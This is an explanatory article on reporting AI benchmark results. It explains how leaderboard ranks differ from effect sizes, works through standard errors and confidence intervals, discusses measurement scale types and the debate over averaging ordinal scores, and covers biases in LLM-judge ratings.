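# Ranks and effect sizes in reporting benchmark comparisons

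## Two ways to report who did better

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. An evaluator runs an AI system on every task, marks each attempt and combines the marks into a single score. On many benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks solved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is mainly for the technical staff who run such tests, but the results also reach people who don't run them, such as procurement specialists and business managers.

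A leaderboard lists systems by score, and a system's rank is its place in that list, with 1 as the best. In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão computes a system's rank as one plus the number of systems with a higher score, plus a half for each other system with the same score. Some leaderboards score systems on tasks with a right answer, such as multiple-choice questions. Open-ended writing has no single right answer, so other leaderboards rely on people choosing between two answers without knowing which systems wrote them, as the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains.

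Someone who has compared two systems can report the result as an order (A came first, B second) or as a size (A's success rate was 3 percentage points higher than B's). The order is easier to take in, and it is enough for a buyer choosing one system when all of them cost the same. The size matters when the buyer has to weigh it against something else, such as price, speed or the trouble of switching. Published comparisons often print a column of scores with the highest in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "highest number is best" mentality and points out that people who bold the top score do not necessarily test whether the lead could be luck.

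### Four systems and 500 tasks

Take an invented benchmark of 500 tasks and four invented systems.

| System | Tasks solved | Score | Rank | Lead over the next system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 405 | 81% | 1 | 3 points |
| B | 390 | 78% | 2 | 3 points |
| C | 375 | 75% | 3 | 15 points |
| D | 300 | 60% | 4 | – |

A point here is a percentage point, so a lead of 3 points means 15 more tasks solved. The gaps between successive scores are 3, 3 and 15 points, but the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 don't show that the last gap is five times as large as the others. If D improved from 60% to 74%, it would solve 70 more tasks, but every rank would stay the same.

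Organisers sometimes award money by rank. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge, a machine-learning contest that Pavão discusses, the top three entrants shared $15,000, and the third-placed score beat the fourth by 0.0001. Awarding prizes by rank requires a cutoff, however close the scores are. But contest rules often state that chance plays no part in the result, and it is hard to be confident of that when the margin is so small.

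### How much of a gap could be luck

A's 81% comes from 500 particular tasks. Another 500 of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score, and statisticians call this variation sampling error. They usually measure it with the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score on one draw of tasks and the score that the system would get over an endless supply of them. When each task is either solved or not, Miller's formula is

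standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For A this gives √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) = 0.0175, or about 1.8 percentage points. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Small tests are therefore very noisy: *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works out a standard error of 4 points for a system that gets half the answers right on a test of 164 questions.

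A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeatedly drew new tasks and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the long-run score.

| System | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 1.8 points | 77.6% to 84.4% |
| B | 78% | 1.9 points | 74.4% to 81.6% |
| C | 75% | 1.9 points | 71.2% to 78.8% |
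| D | 60% | 2.2 points | 55.7% to 64.3% |

These intervals estimate how A and B would compare on tasks beyond the 500. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the institute's statistical guidance in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A solved 15 more of the 500 tasks than B, and the sampling of tasks adds no uncertainty to that difference. A rerun might change it, since many AI systems answer the same question differently from one run to the next. NIST notes that two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who consult a leaderboard have their own tasks in mind, so they usually need generalized accuracy.

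The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. When tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the formula can badly understate the error. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was about three times the one this formula gives.

The gap between two systems has its own standard error. If the four tests are independent, as if each system had faced its own random draw of 500 tasks, the standard error of a gap is the square root of the sum of the two systems' squared standard errors. For A and B, that gives 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −2.0 to 8.0 points, so the data are compatible with A being either better or worse than B.

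A significance test presents the same information another way. If A and B were equally good in the long run, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.24. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so neither A's lead over B nor B's lead over C (p-value 0.26) is significant. C's lead over D is significant. Its interval runs from 9.3 to 20.7 points, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. A non-significant result does not mean that two systems are equal. With about 1,400 tasks per system instead of 500, the same 3-point lead of A over B would just reach significance.

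Evaluators can often get a more precise comparison by giving both systems the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for different systems, so part of the noise cancels. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is feasible.

A larger gap can be less certain than a smaller one. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models on real benchmarks. One leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. The other leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, but the interval runs from 1.0 points behind to 7.2 ahead, so that lead may not be real.

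The invented leaderboard is fairly realistic. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix real problems in 12 software repositories, also has 500 tasks. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gives the example of two leading entries that scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Huang then compared all 45 pairs among the top ten, giving each repository equal weight. In 39 of those pairs, the interval for the gap included zero, the gap was under 2 points, or both.

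Longer tests help to separate models, but even a long test can leave small gaps unresolved. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a published table of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, and testing that many raises the chance of a false positive, so Chandrahas applied a stricter standard to each. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, while a gap of 1.5 points was. The analysis could not be paired because only the overall scores were public. A paired analysis should therefore find at most three non-significant gaps.

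According to Chandrahas, the dominant practice is still to report a single accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas offers software that reports a comparison in one line. For A and B, the line would give a gap of 3.0 points, a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 8.0, a p-value of 0.24 and 500 tasks each. Readers can get the order from the sign of the gap, but they couldn't recover the gap from the order alone.

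### Order in the data and order in the summary

"Ordinal" means concerned only with order, and people use the word for both the data that go into a comparison and the result. Ordinal data contain only order from the moment someone records them. A voter who picks the better of two answers doesn't record whether the choice was close. A reviewer who grades a system's risk as "medium" instead of "high" is choosing between ordered categories with no fixed distance between them.

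An ordinal summary is a ranking made from richer data. The ranks of A, B, C and D are an ordinal summary because they were derived from the number of tasks each one solved. Pavão describes a more careful version from a contest on feature selection (choosing which input variables a model should use). The organisers had an error rate for every entry, but they compared each pair of entries with a significance test and kept only the result, recorded as 1 for better, −1 for worse or 0 for "don't know". They used further criteria to break ties.

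An effect size measures how large a difference is, in a stated unit. The 3-percentage-point difference between A and B is one effect size, and statisticians use several other kinds.

Confusing ordinal data with an ordinal summary leads to bad advice. The owners of a leaderboard that shows only ranks can publish the scores if they have them. But if only votes or grades were recorded, any number for the distance between two systems has to come from a statistical model with its own assumptions.

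### A leaderboard that prints both

Arena, which earlier went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena, builds a numerical leaderboard out of ordinal data. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In one class of votes that Arena began counting in May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, every vote is a plain choice of one answer or the other. Arena fits a rating to each model from the pooled votes, such that a wider gap between two ratings means that voters are more likely to prefer the higher-rated model. On 22 November the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. These were the top five:

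| Rank | Model | Rating | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 7 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 8 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 0 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 5 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 3 |

Third and fourth place have the same rating to the nearest point but different ranks, because LMArena gives every model a unique rank and shows ties in a separate column. The size of the winner's lead can also differ between lists. When Arena (2026) counted only votes on software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon came first again, but with 1,549 against 1,548 for the runner-up.

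The overview page also lists what each model costs, so a buyer can weigh the size of a gap against the difference in price. Gemini 3.8 Flash is in eleventh place, 29 rating points behind the leader, at a median cost of about $0.01 per task against the leader's $0.05. Whether that is a bargain depends on how much 29 points are worth to the buyer, who couldn't make that judgment from the rank alone.

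Arena's full table also shows the uncertainty in each rank and rating. According to an Arena help page (2026), next to the rank is a "rank spread", the range of places that the confidence intervals allow, and next to the rating is a plus-or-minus figure for its confidence interval. In an earlier snapshot of the table, the leading model had a rating of 1,526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had 1,522 ± 5 after 20,779. Both had a rank spread of 1 to 3.

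Arena's rating points and the invented benchmark's percentage points are both units of size, but they are different kinds of number. Arena could add 100 to every rating without changing any gap or any prediction about which model would win a vote, whereas adding 100 to a percentage of tasks solved would make it meaningless.

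## Scale types and meaningful statements about scores

Arena's ratings and percentages of tasks solved lie on different types of scale. Stevens (1946) introduced this classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensations such as loudness, and its members disagreed mainly about what "measurement" means. Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Different rules produce different scales, which differ in how far the numbers can be recoded without losing information. A recoding that preserves all the information is called an admissible transformation.

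| Scale type | What the numbers show | Admissible transformations | Example | Statistics that become available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Number of cases, most common category |
| Ordinal | Also order | Any recoding that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Also relative sizes of differences | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* above 0 | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation |
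| Ratio | Also ratios | *x* → *ax*, with *a* above 0 | Length, counts of objects | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two types. The step from 10 to 20 °C is equal to the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because both scales have an arbitrary zero. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

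### Which statements survive a recoding

Stevens limited which statistics could be used with each type of scale. A mean, for example, required at least an interval scale. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, applies the limits to statements instead, using a definition that Adams, Fagot and Robinson published in 1965. A statement is meaningful on a given scale if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true, so a false statement can be meaningful.

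Three statements about the invented leaderboard show how the test works:

- "A scored higher than B" stays true under any recoding that keeps the order, so it needs only an ordinal scale.
- "C's lead over D is five times B's lead over C" needs an interval scale. Squaring all the scores keeps their order, but C's lead over D is then only 4.4 times B's lead over C.
- "A's score is 1.35 times D's" needs a ratio scale. After adding 100 to every score, A's is only 1.13 times D's.

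The test requires an explanation of why several sets of numbers can be equally good. Representational measurement theory, which Hand describes as the dominant theory of measurement, starts from relations that people can observe between objects. Laying two rigid rods side by side shows which is longer, and any numbering that gives longer rods larger numbers represents that order. Laying two rods end to end can show that together they are exactly as long as a third. If the numbers for the two rods must then add up to the number for the third, only the unit, such as inches or centimetres, can still be chosen freely. The more relations the numbers have to represent, the fewer recodings are admissible.

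Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this theory to the relation "is at least as capable as" between AI systems. Even an ordinal scale of capability requires that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. It also requires that, of any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other. If one system is better at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no single order to represent. An interval or ratio scale needs more structure, and there is no operation on AI systems equivalent to laying rods end to end.

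### An average that changes the winner

Suppose a test has 100 coding tasks and 100 translation tasks. System X solves 90 of the coding tasks and 50 of the translation tasks, and system Y solves 72 of each. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of tasks solved divided by tasks failed, so a score of 90% becomes ln(90/10) = 2.20. A higher percentage always gives higher log-odds, so this recoding preserves the order of scores.

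| System and scale | Coding | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, percentage | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Y, percentage | 72 | 72 | **72** |
| X, log-odds | 2.20 | 0.00 | **1.10** |
| Y, log-odds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Y has the higher mean percentage, but X has the higher mean log-odds. In percentage points, Y's lead in translation (22) is larger than X's lead in coding (18). In log-odds, X's lead in coding (1.25) is larger than Y's lead in translation (0.94), because log-odds stretch the scale near the top. One reason to stretch it is that going from 72 to 90 cuts failures by nearly two-thirds, from 28 to 10, whereas going from 50 to 72 cuts them by less than half.

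If the scores only order ability, neither column of means is more valid than the other. "Y is better on average" is then true under one admissible coding and false under another, so it is not meaningful. "Y solved more of the 200 tasks" is meaningful because it compares two counts, 144 and 140. Someone whose work resembles an even mix of the two kinds of task, and who wants as many done as possible, can use the count and ignore ability.

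Some comparisons of means hold even on an ordinal scale. If a third system, Z, scored 92 and 60, its higher score would beat X's higher score and its lower score would beat X's lower, so Z would have the higher mean under every order-preserving recoding. Hand points out that, in general, if the order of two means stays the same under all such recodings, one whole distribution of scores lies above the other. Neither X's distribution nor Y's lies above the other, because X has both the highest and the lowest of their scores.

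### The scales of common AI scores

The scale type of a score depends on what someone uses it to measure. Perrier classifies leaderboard places as ordinal, a fitted capability score as interval, and training time as ratio.

| Score | Scale type | A statement it supports | A statement it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard place | Ordinal | A finished ahead of B | A leads B by as much as B leads C |
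| Percentage correct, for tasks solved | Ratio | A solved 1.35 times as many tasks as D | A is 1.35 times as able as D |
| Percentage correct, for ability | Perhaps only ordinal | A is abler than D | A gain from 60% to 63% equals one from 78% to 81% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | Ordinal | An answer rated 8 is better than one rated 6 | Going from 6 to 8 is the same improvement as going from 2 to 4 |
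| Letter grade | Ordinal | A B is better than a C | An A and a C are together worth two Bs |
| Fitted ability score | Interval, if the model holds | One gap is twice another | One system is twice as able as another |
| Time taken on a task | Ratio | One run took twice as long as another | The slower run's task was twice as hard |

Percentage correct appears twice because it measures the share of tasks solved directly and another quantity only indirectly. Stevens calls counting the foremost ratio scale, and solved tasks can be counted just as eggs or pennies can. A score of zero is a true zero because it means no tasks were solved, and multiplying A's 81% by five just converts it to 405 tasks out of 500.

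Ability is different, and Hand's example of hunger is a useful parallel. The amount of food an animal eats lies on a ratio scale, but as a measure of hunger it is at best ordinal, because its logarithm would be equally justified. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, make the same point about tests of understanding. One more mark would always represent the same gain in understanding only if every question were equally difficult for everyone.

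In the invented leaderboard, the ratios and gaps between scores depend on the choice of tasks. Suppose that 200 of the 500 tasks are so easy that all four systems solve them. Without those tasks, A has solved 205 and D 100, so A's score is 2.05 times D's instead of 1.35 times. Suppose instead that the organisers add 100 tasks that A, B and C solve and D fails. C's lead over D grows from 75 tasks to 175, while B's lead over C stays at 15. The systems and their order are the same in both cases, although a set of tasks that suited D could have changed the order too.

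Even if scores are only ordinal, their order can yield an interval scale under certain conditions. The main condition, described by Hand, is that two attributes, such as a system's ability and a task's difficulty, combine without interacting. Rasch models, which estimate ability and difficulty together from test results, rely on this structure, so the interval property depends on the model being right. Forcing scores into a bell curve also produces numbers that are fixed up to a choice of zero and unit, but the only information those numbers contain about the systems is their order.

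Researchers can look for evidence of a measure's scale type. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes such a check for an ability measure that uses a reference model to set the complexity of each test item. If the measure is a ratio scale, changing the reference model should only multiply all abilities by a constant, as converting from kelvin to another absolute temperature scale does. If the change also shifts the zero, as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, the measure is not a ratio scale.

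Even a ratio scale does not determine which average to use. Suppose one system takes 1 minute on one task and 5 minutes on another, while a rival takes 2.5 minutes on each. The rival has the lower mean time, at 2.5 minutes against 3, but the first system has the higher mean speed, at 36 tasks an hour against 24. These results don't conflict because time and speed are different quantities, and someone paying for the total time needs the mean time.

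### The dispute over "permissible statistics"

Many textbooks turned Stevens's scheme into a rule about which statistics researchers may compute. For ordinal data, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every order-preserving recoding of ordinal data represents the facts equally well.
2. The order of two means can change from one of these recodings to another.
3. A conclusion that depends on an arbitrary choice of recoding says nothing reliable about the things measured.
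4. Researchers should therefore not draw conclusions from the means of ordinal data.

Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal scores than the textbooks are. In his 1946 paper, he conceded that most scales widely used in psychology are ordinal, that averaging their scores often leads to fruitful results, and that a ban would probably serve no good purpose. But he warned that the means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

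Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, attacked the rule with jokes. Lord (1952), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, called the objection to averaging test scores a "libel". Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, told a story that Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) retell in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the mean of their numbers with the mean of the machine's whole stock and finds that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and that nobody may average them. The statistician invites the professor to keep drawing samples from the machine, and hardly any have a mean as low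 as the students'. The professor concludes that someone tampered with the machine.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that the story, in which a forbidden calculation produces a sensible conclusion, would be a counterexample only if the numbers were nominal for the purpose at hand. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. A machine can be more or less biased towards low numbers, and drawing alternately from two machines gives a mean halfway between theirs. Zand Scholten and Borsboom show that this structure puts bias on an interval scale, where comparing means is legitimate. They add that Lord's little-cited 1954 follow-up recommended order-based statistics when a conclusion about an ordinal property should not depend on the coding.

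Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue more broadly, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, that scale type is not a fixed attribute of data. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her own ticket, treating it as a label, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, treated it as a position in an order and realised that he had arrived too early to win.

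They also object that real data don't fit the four types. Percentages have a ceiling as well as a floor, and a slightly miscalibrated instrument produces numbers that are not quite interval. Treating such numbers as merely ordinal would discard most of their information. Their main complaint is that researchers who obey the rule may miss patterns they did not expect, while ignoring it often teaches them something.

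Hand accepts that researchers may use any method while looking for patterns. The rules are stricter for testing a claim, because a pattern that appears only under one arbitrary coding is unlikely to be interesting. The ticket numbers in the raffle stand for several things at once, each with its own scale type, so the example doesn't show that scale type is a matter of choice. Similarly, someone who checks only which of two sticks is longer uses just the order of their lengths, but length remains a ratio scale.

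The two sides are fairly close in practice. Velleman and Wilkinson want analysts to start with the question and the data, then check whether the conclusion requires a scale that the data could plausibly have. This is much the same as asking whether the conclusion is meaningful in Hand's sense. Whether the X and Y example passes depends on whether its conclusion is about tasks or ability, and no general rule about means would have shown that.

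Part of the dispute was about what the rule meant. In *Measurement and statistics*, Robinson (1965) attributes much of the criticism to a lack of clarity in Stevens's position and restates the position in set theory. The restated test is whether a quantity keeps the same value under every assignment of numbers that represents the same observed relations.

Rank correlation shows why the clarification helps. Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It is usually considered suitable for ordinal data, but Stevens listed it under interval scales because it assumes equal steps between successive ranks. By Robinson's criterion it is fine for ordinal scores, since recoding the scores without changing their order leaves both the ranks and the coefficient unchanged. Stevens was still right about the equal steps. If a second leaderboard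 swaps either A and B or C and D, the coefficient between the two lists is 0.8 in both cases, although A and B were 3 points apart and C and D were 15. The coefficient is therefore a sound measure of agreement in order, but it does not measure how much the underlying scores disagree.

Operationalism, the view that a measurement procedure defines what it measures, offers another defence of averaging. Hand explains that on this view there are no alternative codings, because the procedure produced these particular numbers. The mean of a judge's ratings then describes that judge, with that prompt and rating scale, and it may predict the judge's mean rating on new answers. But this conclusion is about the ratings, and extending it to the quality of the answers requires further evidence.

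### Averaging judges' ratings

Evaluators now often have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade other models' answers. According to Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, leaderboards routinely treat these ordinal ratings as if they were on an interval scale.

The wording of a rating scale can show that its steps are unequal. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, where 7 means just good enough to use without edits and 9 means superior. The step from 6 to 7 makes an answer usable, while the step from 8 to 9 improves an answer that was already usable. Two answers rated 7 and 7 have the same mean as two rated 9 and 5, but both answers in the first pair are usable and only one in the second is.

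Lyu and Thompson compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with workers who had experience in the relevant occupations. All 33 ordered pairs of answers better than chance, and 25 reached an accuracy of at least 60%, with ties counting as half right. The workers rated 61.1% of answers acceptable, while the judges' rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One judge's mean rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its share of acceptable answers was 17.3 percentage points higher because its ratings clustered near the threshold. Only one worker rated each answer, which makes the comparison noisy, but random noise of that kind would not consistently push a judge's mean in one direction.

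A judge can put the answers within each task in the right order and still get the task means wrong. If the judge's score for each answer is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the worker's rating and *a* is positive, the order within a task stays the same. But *a* and *b* could differ from task to task, so the task means could take any values. In real data, Lyu and Thompson found more than 7,000 cases in which a judge reproduced the workers' order within each of two tasks, but the judge's scores and the workers' ratings differed on which task had the higher mean.

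An LLM judge may also exaggerate a difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rated code recovered from compiled software, before and after a language model tidied it up. Both usually preferred the tidied version, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. With 20 pairs and a single human rater, the study can't show whose gap was more accurate.

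The opposite problem arises when a judge uses only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges rating answers from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 gave inflated scores that clustered near the top and were often tied. When a judge rated the same answer ten times, typically at least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating. Averaging more ratings would give a more stable score, but it would not make the steps between scores equal.

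A statistical model can estimate the steps instead of assuming that they are equal. In the version that Katoch and colleagues use, the log-odds of a rating of *k* rather than *k* − 1 are

*θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

where *θ* is the ability of the system, *δ* the difficulty of the prompt, *α* the severity of the judge and *τ*ₖ the threshold for reaching rating *k*. The thresholds can be any distance apart. A severe judge has a high *α*, so a system doesn't lose ability points merely because it drew a strict judge.

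The thresholds can also show that a rating scale isn't working. They should rise with *k*, since a higher rating should require a better answer. If two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the rating between them is never the most likely one, whatever the quality of the answer. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found disordered thresholds in several scales used by LLM raters, even though the raters agreed closely on most of them. Merging neighbouring ratings would probably fix the milder cases.

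Researchers who study human ratings have had similar models for years but seldom use them. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Of 257 tests that compared several groups or factors at once, 71 were forms of analysis of variance, which assumes evenly spaced ratings. Only ten analyses used models designed for ordered categories. They cite work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that assuming even spacing can produce false positives, hide real effects and reverse the order of two groups.

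Some evaluation software now makes this distinction. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test early once the results are precise enough. The tool treats scores on a 0-to-10 rubric as ordered categories and estimates the most common category instead of the mean. To check the tool, Pilditch nevertheless compared mean scores from full and shortened runs. Using the mean is reasonable here because both figures came from the same ratings and the comparison only tested whether stopping early would have changed the result.

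## What a ranking keeps and what it discards

Ranking keeps the order of a benchmark's scores and discards any other information they carry, so it loses nothing only if the scores carry no information beyond their order. Many different sets of scores produce the same ranks, so readers can't recover the scores from the ranks.

There are about 2.6 billion ways for four systems to solve different numbers of the 500 tasks with A first, B second, C third and D fourth. Here are four of them:

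| Solved by A | Solved by B | Solved by C | Solved by D | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 390 | 375 | 300 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 500 | 499 | 498 | 497 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The ranks record which system in each pair scored higher, and nothing else.

### Gaps and levels

A ranking shows a new leader in the same way whether its lead is large or small. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with 30.2%. The previous record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. It led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

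Ranks also hide whether the best system is any good. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Every game was fully solved by at least two of the ten people who tried it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best four models scored 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

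| Month in 2026 | Leading model | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1 |

Someone who saw only the ranks in March could have chosen Claude Opus 4.6 for this kind of work, when the sensible choice was to use none of the listed models.

A score's level means little without the test conditions. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while an alternative setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the alternative. Fable 5.2 beats it by 16 points on the standard setup but loses by 2 on the alternative, where Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%.

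### Patterns and uncertainty

Combining the results of many tasks into one score discards some information before anyone ranks the systems. Publishing the overall scores next to the ranks doesn't restore it.

A solved 15 more tasks than B, but the totals don't show which tasks each system solved. B may have solved none of the 95 tasks that A failed, in which case it adds nothing for someone who already has A. B may also have solved all 95, in which case someone who could run both systems and recognise a correct answer would get all 500 tasks done.

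A model with a high overall score can also have serious weaknesses. On Taiwanese examination questions, one model in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) scored 97–98% in clinical medicine but 43–50% in a group of law subjects. Its overall rank would therefore be of little use to a law firm.

The model ranked first overall may not come first on most of the individual evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon came first on four of the index's nine evaluations. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a rating of 1,678 against Carbon's 1,609, although its overall score was 13 points lower. A buyer who mainly wants help with office work might reasonably prefer Kimi.

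A single score also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Suppose two systems each attempt every task four times and get 97% of their attempts right. If one always fails the same 3% of tasks, it solves the other 97% on all four attempts. If the other system's failures are random, it solves only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of tasks on all four attempts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models within 2 points of each other on a single try were therefore up to 12 points apart in consistency. The researchers built each family from a prompt that at least one of five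 earlier models had failed, so the results apply to known weak spots rather than to easy questions in general. The results still matter to anyone who wants to automate a routine task without checking every answer.

A plain ranking also omits uncertainty. A 3-point lead puts A above B whether the test has 500 tasks or 50,000, but luck could easily explain the lead only on the smaller test. evaluma's *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*, a tutorial for a software package, simulates four models on ten datasets. The models in second and third place have mean scores of 0.660 and 0.649, but the simulation drew their scores from distributions centred on 0.68 and 0.72 respectively, so the ranking reverses their true order. With so few datasets and that much variation, this would happen about one time in six.

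The tutorial also describes three comparisons in which a ranking by mean score would put the same model first. The estimated probability that this model is better by more than a chosen margin is about 100% in one comparison, 61% in another and 0% in the third.

Organisers can account for some of the uncertainty when they assign ranks. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire 95% confidence interval lies above its own. Under that rule, A, B and C would share first place and D would be fourth.

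### Who else is on the list

A score describes one system's results, but a rank also depends on the other systems being compared. If system A is in first place with 405 tasks solved and four new systems solve 410, 415, 420 and 425, A falls to fifth with the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 similarly fell in rank while its score rose by a point. It led the Intelligence Index with 58 points on 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index's fifth version, but Carbon overtook it the next day. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places, Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 and Carbon had 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* put Opus 5.5 at 59, which made it fifth at best.

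A fall in rank is not evidence that a system has got worse, and a first place may only mean that the list left out stronger rivals. The length of the list also matters. Fifth place is last on a list of five but in the top 2% of the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. New entries don't change the order of two systems already on a list sorted by score, although they can in some rankings that combine several benchmarks.

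### When order is enough to choose

For some decisions, none of these losses matters. The argument for choosing by rank runs as follows:

1. The buyer cares about one criterion, such as the share of tasks solved.
2. The systems cost the same and are equally easy to adopt.
3. The ranking puts the systems in the right order on that criterion.
4. The buyer should therefore choose the first-ranked system, however small its lead.

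In practice, the third premise is uncertain, but the buyer doesn't need statistical significance. A's lead over B could be luck, but the evidence favours A, and choosing A by mistake is no worse than choosing B by mistake. The buyer does need to know that the leader is good enough to be worth using.

The conclusion no longer follows if the prices differ:

1. A more expensive system is worth buying only if its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost.
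2. The extra benefit depends on how many more tasks it solves.
3. The ranks are the same whether it solves one more task or a hundred more.
4. The ranks therefore can't settle the choice.

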